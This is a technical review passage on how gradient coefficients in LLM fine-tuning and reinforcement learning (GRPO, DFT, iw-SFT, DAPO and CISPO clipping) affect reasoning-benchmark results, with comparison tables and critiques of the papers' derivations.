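Tang and colleagues also varied the balance between positive and negative advantages on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Multiplying the positive advantages by 2 had much the same effect as multiplying the negative ones by 0.5, so the ratio mattered more than the absolute size. Validation scores were best when positive advantages were weighted half as strongly as negative ones.

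This setting changes the noise, but it also shifts weight from hard prompts to easy ones. If we subtract the success rate $p$ from the reward and then halve the positive coefficients, the gap between the coefficients of correct and incorrect responses is multiplied by $(1+p)/2$, which is 0.55 at $p=0.1$ and 0.95 at $p=0.9$. Weighted-REINFORCE does not shift weight this way because it scales fixed rewards.

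The sign of a coefficient doesn't determine what happens to entropy either. Tang and colleagues changed the advantages of the most likely or least likely 20% of tokens and found four different effects, all of which already appear in the three-token model. Its probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and its entropy is 0.90. One step of size 1 changes the entropy as follows:

| Token | Coefficient +1 | Coefficient −1 |
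|---|---|---|
| Likely (0.6) | falls to 0.73 | rises to 0.98 |
| Unlikely (0.1) | rises to 1.08 | falls to 0.69 |

Penalizing wrong answers therefore preserves diversity only when the penalty lands on likely tokens, as it mostly does with on-policy data.

### Negative feedback in small models

In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters using versions of GRPO with parts removed. They used 1,800 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and updated only a small set of added parameters. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format, so it was never negative.

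One variant set all negative advantages to zero. Another, RGRA, kept GRPO's advantages but dropped the importance ratio and clipping. A third used the raw rewards as coefficients. The scores are averages over five English mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 32.8 | 17.2 |
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| GRPO, positive advantages only | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
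| RGRA | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |
| Rejection sampling (RAFT) | 8.7 | 36.0 | 19.0 |
| REINFORCE with raw rewards | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |

(The paper prints 13.4 for the untrained Llama model, but its five scores average 17.2.)

Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is indispensable. This is fair for the 0.5B model, whose reward and answer length collapsed within 20 steps when it was trained with positive advantages only or with RAFT. Removing the negative advantages lowered the two larger models' scores by 1.6 and 0.3 points. These models did not collapse immediately, but their rewards stagnated during training and their answers gradually got shorter.

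The reward may have contributed to the collapse. If all eight answers are wrong and only one has the right format, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get. The paper's version of RAFT trains on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, so it trains on a wrong answer whenever the whole group is wrong, which happens often with weak models.

Dividing by length is another likely cause, because it favours short correct answers. Full GRPO counteracts this by also penalising short wrong answers more strongly, but positive-only training doesn't penalise wrong answers at all.

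The cleanest comparison in the table is between RGRA and REINFORCE with raw rewards, which differ only in the group-relative advantage. Subtracting a baseline leaves the direction of each prompt's average update almost unchanged, yet RGRA scored 7.4 points higher on the 1.5B model, 3.9 on the 0.5B model and 1.2 on Llama. Before training, these models solved 61%, 42% and 38% of the GSM8K test problems. If a model solves a fraction $p$ of problems, its raw 1-or-0 reward has a mean square of $p$, and centring reduces this to $p(1-p)$. That is a reduction by a factor of 2.6, 1.7 and 1.6 for the three models, so the baseline helped more where it removed more noise. However, three models are too few to establish a trend, and RGRA also differs from REINFORCE in dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does.

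### Which wrong answers are worth penalizing

GRPO gives every wrong answer in a group the same coefficient and every token within an answer the same advantage, even though a wrong answer can contain mostly correct steps. *TTPO* (2026) warns that this is a particular problem when only the wrong answers receive a GRPO update, because no correct answers then offset the penalties on tokens in correct steps.

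With enough samples, the penalties on harmless tokens cancel out. Suppose two interchangeable words have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and half of all answers are wrong whichever word the model uses. The common word is pushed by −0.1 in 45% of samples and by +0.9 in 5%, which averages to zero. With only a few samples, the rare word seldom appears, so most updates penalize the common word even though it didn't make the answers wrong.

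Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, showed how much good reasoning wrong answers contain. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 19,000 long answers, either all correct or all wrong. Training on the wrong answers raised the AIME 2024 score to 41.7%, compared with 52.8% for the correct answers and 10.0% for the standard instruction-tuned model.

A further experiment reduced the penalty on good steps within wrong answers. A language model and a step-scoring reward model labelled each step, and steps that both accepted received half the usual negative coefficient. These steps contained 22% of the tokens in wrong answers. The average score over four mathematics and coding benchmarks rose from 67.4 with uniform penalties to 68.5.

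Rejection sampling on the same data scored 64.6, below the starting model's 66.1. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of negative samples. But their rejection-sampling run used three times the maximum learning rate and, judging by its batch size and number of epochs, over four times as many updates. All the data also came from the frozen starting model, so the comparison is weak evidence about on-policy coefficients.

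*GAW-PO* tests the size of a penalty separately from its placement. Multiplying every rejected token's weight in DPO by 0.489 recovered much of the stability of the paper's token-specific weights, which have the same average. The token-specific weights still scored 2.09 points higher than the uniform ones and 3.36 points higher than random ones. The benefit therefore comes partly from penalizing less and partly from choosing which tokens to penalize.

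Other studies weight or compare whole answers. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives larger weights to wrong answers to which the model assigns high probability. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found that a model learned more from plausible wrong answers to multiple-choice questions than from irrelevant ones. Their method trains a second model to imitate wrong answers and subtracts its log-probabilities at test time, so it doesn't test a negative gradient coefficient directly.

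Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tried the idea in DPO. They trained a separate model to write well-formatted, convincing solutions with wrong final answers, then used these as the rejected answers for models that had already been through GRPO. Ordinary rejected samples made all three models worse than GRPO alone. The convincing ones made them better, but only slightly:

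| Average over seven benchmarks | Qwen 7B | Qwen 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| then DPO with ordinary wrong answers | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| then DPO with convincing wrong answers | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

The paper's own averages are lower because they divide the sum of seven scores by eight. The gains over GRPO are 0.3 to 0.6 points, much smaller than the 2.03% in the abstract. On Qwen 7B, the entire gain comes from ARC, and the combined score on the other six benchmarks fell slightly.

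At the first DPO step, every rejected answer has a coefficient of $-\beta/2$, however convincing it is. The two DPO runs therefore differ at first only in their data. Their coefficients start to differ only later, and only if the model separates the obvious pairs quickly, which shrinks those pairs' weights.

### Which differences in the coefficient mattered

The studies seem to disagree about whether correct answers are enough. Much of the disagreement disappears when the outcome measure and the size of the model are taken into account:

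| Model and measure | Correct answers only | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen 7B, accuracy | 56.1 | 56.3 |
| Xiong and colleagues, LLaMA 3B, accuracy | 27.6 | 28.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen 7B, Pass@1 | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen 7B, Pass@256 | 75.7 | 81.0 |
| Carrino and colleagues, Qwen 1.5B, accuracy | 35.7 | 37.3 |
| Carrino and colleagues, Llama 1B, accuracy | 19.8 | 20.1 |
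| Carrino and colleagues, Qwen 0.5B, accuracy | 17.0 | 25.6 |

Negative coefficients improved single-answer accuracy by less than two points, except in the smallest model. They had a much larger effect on the chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Xiong and colleagues did not measure that chance, but they did observe the loss of entropy that accompanies a drop in it. The sign of the coefficient can therefore predict diversity even when it hardly affects single-answer accuracy.

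Reward coding explains another disagreement. With rewards of +1 and −1, every answer in an all-wrong group gets a negative coefficient, so dropping the group can help. With rewards of 1 and 0, those coefficients are already zero, so dropping the group changes nothing. Xiong and colleagues' main finding therefore cannot explain why raw rewards did so badly for Carrino and colleagues, whose all-wrong groups received small positive coefficients at most. Neither REINFORCE baseline subtracts a reference reward suited to the prompt.

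The base model matters most for negative-only training, which worked on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in both studies that tried it but failed on the distilled model and on Qwen3-8B-Base. The success rate may partly explain this, but a noise calculation doesn't predict garbled text. The length of training probably matters too.

Dividing by the standard deviation has the least support. It changes how much weight each prompt gets, but the only direct test showed little benefit, and it used one 3B model and measured only training reward. In experiments on fixed data, softer penalties on the good parts of wrong answers raised scores by one or two points.

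The expected update alone would have predicted few of these results. It is the same for correct-only and wrong-only training, yet their Pass@256 averages differ by almost eight points. It is also nearly the same with and without a baseline, yet adding one changed results by up to 7.4 points. Noise and the probability of the penalized tokens would have predicted more of the results, but their separate contributions remain uncertain because no experiment has yet tested both reward codings on several base models while measuring both accuracy and Pass@$k$.

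## Supervised fine-tuning rewritten as reinforcement learning

SFT gives every token of every demonstration a coefficient of 1. Since 2025, several papers have rewritten SFT as a form of reinforcement learning, concluded that this constant is a flaw, and replaced it with a weight that depends on the model. One of them, *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, August 2025), proposed dynamic fine-tuning (DFT).

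### The identity behind dynamic fine-tuning

Take a prompt $q$ with a single demonstration $o^*$. Wu and colleagues write the SFT gradient as a sum over all possible answers, in which an indicator removes everything except the demonstration. They then multiply and divide by the model's probability:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o^*\mid q)=\sum_o\mathbb{1}[o=o^*]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{\mathbb{1}[o=o^*]}{\pi_\theta(o\mid q)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\Big].$$

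The right-hand side has the form of a policy gradient. The model samples its own answers, and an answer receives a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(o\mid q)$ if it matches the demonstration exactly and zero otherwise. Wu and colleagues attribute SFT's weaknesses to the division by this probability. They argue that it produces excessive gradients when the model assigns a demonstration low probability, which destabilizes training and causes overfitting to rare tokens.

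Their remedy is to multiply the loss by the probability again. The probability of a whole answer is too small to use, so DFT multiplies each token's loss by that token's own probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}=-\sum_t \text{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(o^*_t\mid q,o^*_{<t})\big)\,\log\pi_\theta(o^*_t\mid q,o^*_{<t}).$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats the probability as a constant during differentiation, so DFT's gradient coefficient is the token's probability. Because $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$, DFT in effect maximizes the sum of the demonstration tokens' probabilities instead of their log-probabilities.

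The push on the chosen token's own logit is $1-\pi$ under SFT and $\pi(1-\pi)$ under DFT:

| Probability of the token | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| DFT | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

SFT makes the largest updates on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability, while DFT's updates are largest at a probability of 0.5 and nearly vanish for tokens with a probability near zero.

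### Whether the instability follows

The identity is correct, but it only changes the sampling distribution. Any likelihood loss can be rewritten this way, including the pretraining loss, with the text corpus in place of the demonstrations. If the identity implied that SFT is unstable, it would also imply that pretraining is.

The inverse probability would matter if someone estimated the SFT gradient by sampling from the model. A 200-token demonstration whose tokens have an average log-probability of −0.3 has a total probability of about $10^{-26}$. Nearly every sample would get a coefficient of 0, and about one in $10^{26}$ would get a coefficient of $10^{26}$. The coefficients would average 1 but have an enormous variance. In practice, SFT takes the demonstration from the data set, so the coefficient is always 1 and the inverse probability is never calculated.

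A single token's low probability doesn't make the SFT gradient explode. Wu and colleagues write the gradient as $\nabla\pi/\pi$ and argue that the division amplifies updates for unlikely tokens, but $\nabla\pi$ contains a factor of $\pi$ that cancels it. When a token's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, $1/\pi$ rises from 100 to 10,000, while the gradient with respect to the token's logit rises only from 0.99 to 0.9999.

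The implied reward also changes with every update. Its expected value is $\pi_\theta(o^*\mid q)\times 1/\pi_\theta(o^*\mid q)=1$ for every model that gives the demonstration nonzero probability, so SFT cannot be maximizing it. The identity between the SFT and reinforcement learning gradients holds only if the reward is frozen at its current value for each step. Wu and colleagues say the characterization serves "solely as a theoretical lens".

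*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) avoids these problems by describing SFT as reward-weighted training on a fixed data distribution, where every demonstration has a reward of +1. The coefficient is then 1, and the description still includes the data source.

The diagnosis is right only in that SFT pushes harder on unlikely tokens than on likely ones, which follows from the logarithm in its loss. This can do harm when an unlikely token is a mistake or an arbitrary choice of words, but the token may also be something the model needs to learn.

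An ablation in the same paper also counts against the theory. Weighting a demonstration by its full probability gives $\nabla\pi_\theta(o^*\mid q)$, the exact policy gradient for a reward of 1 on an exact match. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.8 on five mathematics benchmarks after training this way, compared with 15.9 before training, because the weights were tiny and very uneven. Weighting by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which gives all tokens of an answer the same moderate weight, raised the average to 17.2. Ordinary SFT reached 18.0 and token-level DFT reached 31.6. DFT's gain therefore comes from weighting tokens within an answer differently, which does not follow from the reinforcement-learning derivation.

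Token-level DFT also has a different optimum from SFT. Suppose the demonstrations continue a context with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. SFT settles at those proportions, while DFT moves all the probability to A. This fits what Wu and colleagues observed on the training data, where DFT made some tokens much more likely and others much less likely. The least likely tokens were mostly connecting words and punctuation, where several continuations often work equally well.

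### When ignoring unlikely tokens helps

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, and DFT beat SFT on average with all of them. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, tested essentially the same objective on four of these models. They also tried SFT without the tokens whose probability is below 0.2. The scores are averages over the same five benchmarks:

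| Model | SFT (Wu) | DFT (Wu) | SFT (Li) | DFT (Li) | SFT without unlikely tokens (Li) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.3 | 11.0 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 9.8 | 18.1 | 11.1 | 19.1 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.0 | 31.6 | 17.0 | 32.8 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.6 | 37.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 | 38.2 |

The two sets of results agree closely. In the last column, every remaining token has SFT's coefficient of 1, yet the scores match DFT's. On these data, nearly all the benefit comes from leaving out the least likely tokens, and the exact weights on the others hardly matter.

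Li and colleagues went further and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only on the 10% of tokens to which it already assigned the highest probability, which gave the largest improvement. SFT produces only small gradients on such tokens, so the demonstrations probably taught this model little new mathematics, and much of the difference between the methods comes from how much they avoid damaging the model.

DFT beat SFT at all four learning rates that Wu and colleagues tested, between $10^{-5}$ and $2\times10^{-4}$, so a smaller effective learning rate does not explain its lead. The lead shrank with better training data but did not disappear. When trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, the 1.5B model scored 29.2 with SFT and 38.2 with DFT. In code generation, SFT lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's HumanEval score from 62.2 to 54.9, while DFT raised it to 67.7.

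DFT's coefficient also improved offline rejection sampling. Wu and colleagues sampled four answers to each question from the 1.5B base model and kept about 140,000 correct ones. The model trained on these answers averaged 24.0 with a coefficient of 1 and 35.4 with DFT's coefficient. GRPO averaged 32.0, but it used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which Yan, Schwing and Wang later found too low for this kind of baseline.

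### When it prevents learning

The same weighting fails when the model lacks the knowledge in the demonstrations. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues report this result themselves and recommend SFT for teaching facts.

Li and colleagues show that the outcome depends on how much probability the model assigns to the demonstrations before training. They compared mathematics with medical questions and with puzzles that require reading words drawn in large letters made of smaller characters.

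| Task and model | Average token probability before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.5 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

The push on the logit explains the bottom row. In a model with one logit and two possible tokens, trained in very small steps, DFT needs 19 times as much training as SFT at the same learning rate to raise the right token's probability from 1% to 50%, but only 3% more to raise it from 90% to 99%.

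After training on the puzzles, DFT had also given the training tokens a lower average probability than SFT had. DFT is designed to maximize that average, so it did worse than SFT on its own objective, and the problem lies in optimization rather than generalization. On mathematics, by contrast, DFT's advantage grew when Li and colleagues moved from a 3B to a 32B model. They suggest checking the average token probability before choosing a loss, but warn that a model can also assign high probability to wrong answers.

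### Other rewards behind SFT

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect the two methods through a reward that does not change with the model. Suppose a distribution $\mu$ produces answers and a curator keeps the good ones, so that $R$ is 1 for a kept answer and 0 otherwise. Since $x\geq1+\log x$, the expected reward of the trained model satisfies

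$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}[R]=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}R\Big]\geq\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu}\Big[\Big(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}\Big)R\Big].$$

SFT on the kept answers maximizes the right-hand side, which raises a lower bound on the reward. The bound is exact where $\pi_\theta=\mu$ and loosens as $\pi_\theta$ moves away from $\mu$. For example, when the ratio $\pi_\theta/\mu$ is 0.1, the bound replaces it with −1.3.

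Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by adding importance weights, a method they call iw-SFT. In the version that *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses as a baseline, each token's weight is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under a reference model, clipped to between 0.2 and 1.8. If the reference is the starting model, every weight is 1 at the start of training, so a token with probability 0.01 gets its full SFT coefficient, which is 100 times its coefficient under DFT.

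Wu and colleagues compared DFT with iw-SFT. DFT did better on four of the five models, but on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B the gap was small (31.6 against 30.3), and on Qwen2.5-Math-7B iw-SFT led by 39.6 to 37.2. Both methods scored far above SFT on the Qwen models. A method can therefore achieve most of DFT's gain on these models without suppressing rare tokens from the start, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the weight SFT gives rare tokens is its main defect.

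Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, link SFT to DPO. The link is DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Wang and colleagues begin with a different aim from DPO's, which is to match the distribution of the demonstrations while a KL penalty keeps the model near the base model. They turn this into a search for a reward function and its best policy, and then insert the closed form that DPO uses. If total variation distance measures the mismatch, the objective becomes the average implicit reward of the demonstrations. The reference model has no trainable parameters, so only $\beta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ remains, which is the SFT gradient times a constant. (The step holds only while the rewards stay within a bounded range, a limit that the SFT loss does not enforce.)

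On this account, SFT raises the implicit reward of a demonstration, and DPO raises the reward of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The coefficient is always $\beta$ in SFT but $\pm\beta\,\sigma(-h)$ in DPO, where $h$ depends on the reference model. In SFT the reference model drops out, so nothing keeps the trained model close to it.

Wang and colleagues compensate by lowering SFT's learning rate. In the best case, this raised the win rate measured after a later round of DPO from 15.6% to 21.5% on an instruction-following benchmark. But a lower learning rate only slows the model's movement, while a KL penalty can also pull it back toward the reference model. The gain is therefore better evidence that the usual learning rate was too high than that SFT and DPO share a reward.

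### Group Fine-Tuning

*GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) accepts the inverse-probability diagnosis and also criticizes SFT for learning from only one answer per prompt. Its method, Group Fine-Tuning, builds a group of eight answers: one demonstration, three answers from the much larger Qwen2.5-Math-72B, and four samples from the model itself. It then computes each answer's advantage as GRPO does.

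The method then limits the weight of unlikely tokens. According to the paper's description, a token with a probability of at least $\tau$ keeps its ordinary gradient, and one below $\tau$ has its gradient multiplied by its probability. With advantage $A$, the coefficient is

$$GC_{\text{GFT}}=\begin{cases}A\,\pi_\theta & \text{if }\pi_\theta<\tau\\ A & \text{if }\pi_\theta\geq\tau.\end{cases}$$

The printed gradient also divides by $\pi_\theta$, which contradicts this description. For $\tau=0.1$, a token with probability 0.2 would get $5A$ instead of $A$. Since the answers come from a ready-made group, nothing would cancel the factor $1/\pi_\theta$, and the formula would introduce the inverse weighting that the method is meant to remove.

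The limit is better justified for wrong answers. When a token in a wrong answer has probability 0.01, GFT cuts its penalty to a hundredth of its size, which weakens the squeezing effect. SFT has no penalties, so it doesn't gain this benefit.

Gan and colleagues compared GFT with several methods, including the one in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which ties DFT-like reweighting to the base model for stability. The table averages their scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

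| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 48.3 | 36.6 |
| SFT | 46.8 | 53.6 | 40.0 |
| DFT | 49.7 | 56.8 | 40.8 |
| Anchored SFT | 43.6 | 58.5 | 36.7 |
| GRPO | 49.4 | 58.8 | 37.8 |
| GFT without the larger model's answers | 52.5 | 59.3 | 39.1 |
| GFT | 54.9 | 61.8 | 41.3 |

GFT has the highest average for all three models, but without the larger model's answers it falls below SFT on DeepSeekMath. Those answers add 2.2 to 2.5 points, more than the "marginal changes" that Gan and colleagues describe. On the 7B Qwen model, GFT without them leads GRPO by only 0.4 points. Gan and colleagues attribute such small gaps to the group advantages that both methods use, which would mean that the limit on unlikely tokens contributes little. GFT uses fewer prompts than SFT (10,000 against 100,000), but with eight answers to each.

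The table also provides an independent test of DFT, which leads SFT by only 0.8 to 3.2 points. On the MATH benchmark, the 1.5B model scores 64.4 with DFT, close to the 64.9 that Wu and colleagues report on a 500-problem subset. The results differ mainly in the SFT score, which is 60.7 in the table and 43.8 in Wu and colleagues' results. Wu and colleagues sampled test answers at temperature 1, which favours a model that gives little probability to unusual tokens and may explain part of the gap.

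*S-GRPO* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) goes in the other direction and derives SFT from GRPO. It treats the demonstration as a group of one answer and replaces the advantage with a reward of 1, because GRPO's advantage for a single answer is zero divided by zero. The derivation therefore removes the comparison between answers that defines GRPO. The paper's training method, for questions about images, adds the demonstration only when every sampled answer fails, much as HPT switches to SFT. The demonstration then gets the same coefficient that GRPO gives the only correct answer in a group.

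### Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains only on the demonstrations and weights each prompt as a whole. Before each update, the model answers the prompt $K$ times, and a rule checks the answers. Every token of the demonstration then gets the coefficient $1-\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers. With $K=2$, as in the main experiments, the coefficient is 1, 0.5 or 0.

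The weight comes from REINFORCE with the success rate $p$ as its baseline, which gives a correct answer an advantage of $1-p$. Wen and colleagues replace the correct sample with the demonstration and treat it as certain to appear. They acknowledge that the result is a substitute for the policy gradient, "not an algebraic identity".

The substitution changes the objective, because the baseline now applies to answers from a data set. Suppose, generously, that the demonstration has the same gradient as the model's average correct answer, $\nabla_\theta p/p$. The expected update is then

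$$(1-p)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p}=\nabla_\theta\big(\log p-p\big),$$

which weights prompts by 9 at $p=0.1$, by 1 at $p=0.5$ and by 0.11 at $p=0.9$. REINFORCE weights them all equally. Wen and colleagues also prove that their gradient has a smaller mean square than SFT's, but any rule that shrinks the coefficients has this property.

DFT and online self-weighting are both presented as bringing SFT closer to reinforcement learning, but they tend to have opposite effects. DFT reduces the weight of demonstrations that are unlikely under the model, while online self-weighting reduces the weight of prompts that the model already solves. A training run could combine them, because DFT weights tokens and online self-weighting weights prompts. But the analogy with reinforcement learning does not determine which coefficient SFT should have.

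Wen and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on 10,000 multiple-choice mathematics questions, with demonstrations from the 235B model of the same family. GRPO used eight samples per prompt. Each cell gives accuracy on MATH-500, then Pass@16 on AIME 2025:

| Model | Before | SFT | Self-weighted | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 22.0; 3.3 | 24.2; 3.3 | 24.2; 10.0 | 36.2; 0.0 |
| 1.7B | 56.4; 20.0 | 52.2; 10.0 | 57.4; 23.3 | 59.4; 13.3 |
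| 4B | 69.6; 23.3 | 76.4; 26.7 | 79.0; 36.7 | 71.4; 23.3 |

Self-weighting matches or beats SFT in every comparison. The AIME differences are two to four problems out of 30. On the 1.7B model, the method does little more than avoid the harm SFT causes.

Wen and colleagues tested whether smaller updates alone would have the same effect by giving the 0.6B model random weights with the same average. It scored 21.4 on MATH-500, compared with 24.0 for weights based on four samples. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 15.2 with the random weights and 20.7 with the sample-based ones. Guessing among GPQA's four options would give 25, so the larger gain on GPQA may reflect better-formatted answers more than better reasoning.

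## Clipping and out-of-date samples in large training runs

*DeepSeekMath* derives its gradient coefficients by assuming one update per batch, so that every answer is sampled from the same version of the model that is being updated. Large training runs rarely meet this condition.

Most large training runs make several updates on each batch. Sampling takes as long as the longest answers, and extra hardware doesn't shorten that, so developers sample many answers at once and split them across several updates. *DAPO* (2025), a report by ByteDance and academic partners, describes a run on Qwen2.5-32B that sampled 16 answers to each of 512 prompts and made 16 updates on the 8,192 answers. Only the first update used answers from the current model, and by the last, the answers were 15 updates out of date.

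Some systems also sample asynchronously, so the trainer updates the weights while the model is still generating answers. Different parts of a long answer can then come from different versions of the model.

Even a single update per batch doesn't make the data exactly on-policy. Usually an inference engine generates the answers and a separate training engine computes the gradients. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the two engines use different low-level routines, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token even when they hold the same weights. The answers therefore come from a slightly different distribution than that of the model being trained.

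### The coefficient with a ratio and a mask

PPO and GRPO deal with old answers through the clipped objective $\min(\rho_tA,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A)$, where $\rho_t$ is the importance ratio. Take a token with a positive advantage. While $\rho_t$ is at most $1+\varepsilon$, the minimum is $\rho_tA$, and its gradient is $\rho_tA\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. Above $1+\varepsilon$, the minimum is the constant $(1+\varepsilon)A$, which has no gradient. For a negative advantage, the gradient vanishes when $\rho_t$ falls below $1-\varepsilon$. Leaving out the KL term, the coefficient is

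$$GC_t=M_t\,\rho_t\,A,\qquad M_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } A>0 \text{ and } \rho_t>1+\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{if } A<0 \text{ and } \rho_t<1-\varepsilon\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The mask $M_t$ corresponds to the stability mask in the unified estimator of Lv and colleagues. It works in only one direction, so if a token in a wrong answer has become five times as likely since sampling, the mask does not exclude it and its penalty is five times the usual size.

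The mask removes a token's own gradient, but the token's probability can still move further past the limit because updates on other tokens change the same parameters.

### Why the limit affects rare tokens first

A limit on the ratio allows a likely token a much larger absolute change than a rare one. *DAPO* illustrates this with tokens at 0.01 and 0.9. The table adds one at 0.5, and gives the probability at which each token loses its gradient:

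| Probability at sampling | Favoured, limit 0.2 | Favoured, limit 0.28 | Penalized, limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | never (1.08) | never (1.15) | 0.72 |

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a favoured token whose probability starts above $1/1.2\approx0.83$ cannot reach the upper clipping limit. A token with probability 0.01 reaches it after its logit rises by 0.18, while a token with probability 0.5 needs a rise of 0.41. The rare token also gets there faster because the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is almost twice as large.

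The limit applies to each batch separately, so a rare token can still become common over many batches. If its probability grows by at most a fifth per batch, it needs at least 22 batches to rise from 0.01 to 0.5, or 16 if the limit is 0.28.

*DAPO* reports that entropy fell quickly in its first runs with PPO and GRPO, and that answers within some groups became nearly identical. The tokens that hit the upper clipping limit had an average probability below 0.2. *DAPO* therefore raises the upper limit to 0.28, after which entropy stayed higher. It keeps the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero.

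The effect on accuracy was small. *DAPO* adds its changes one after another and reports the score on AIME 2024:

| Training, each row adding one change | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalize overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Weight all tokens equally | 42 |
| Replace groups whose answers all agree | 50 |

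Raising the limit added two points, which is less than one problem out of 30. Because the changes are cumulative, the table doesn't show what the higher limit would do alone or if it were added last. It supports the claim about entropy better than a claim about accuracy.

### CISPO: limiting the ratio and keeping the token

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a more specific problem with clipping. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often mark a change of direction in reasoning, and the base model rarely used them. After the first update on a batch, their ratios were often already above the upper limit, so clipping excluded them from the remaining updates. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates per batch, and raising the upper limit, as DAPO does, helped less than MiniMax had hoped.

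Its method, CISPO, puts a cap on the ratio and drops the mask. A token that exceeds the cap keeps a coefficient of the cap times its advantage. The table compares the coefficients for advantages of +1 and −1, using a cap of 1.28 for illustration:

| Advantage and ratio | GRPO, limits 0.2 | DAPO, limits 0.2 and 0.28 | CISPO, cap 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, ratio 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| +1, ratio 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.28 |
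| −1, ratio 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −1, ratio 2 | −2 | −2 | −1.28 |

CISPO thus still updates the policy where GRPO's clipping sets the gradient to zero, and it makes smaller updates where GRPO's penalty is unbounded. Capping the ratio introduces a small bias, because the capped ratio no longer fully corrects for samples drawn from an older policy.

MiniMax compared CISPO, DAPO and GRPO by training Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO's mathematics problems. CISPO reached DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half as many steps. The CISPO runs also used DAPO's replacement of uniform groups and its length penalty, so the comparison with DAPO comes closer to isolating the clipping rule than the comparison with GRPO does. The results cover only one benchmark and one base model.

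Even with CISPO, the full training run of MiniMax's 456-billion-parameter model had problems. When MiniMax allowed longer answers, the later parts of some answers turned into garbled text. Wrong answers were lengthening faster than correct ones, so large negative gradients accumulated near the end of the permitted length. The remedies included stopping repetitive answers early, changing how the loss averages over tokens, and lowering CISPO's cap.

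### GSPO: one ratio for a whole answer

A month later, *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) took the opposite approach and let clipping discard far more tokens. Its method, GSPO, gives every token in an answer the coefficient $M\,s\,\hat A$, where $s$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token ratios and the mask $M$ keeps or drops the whole answer.

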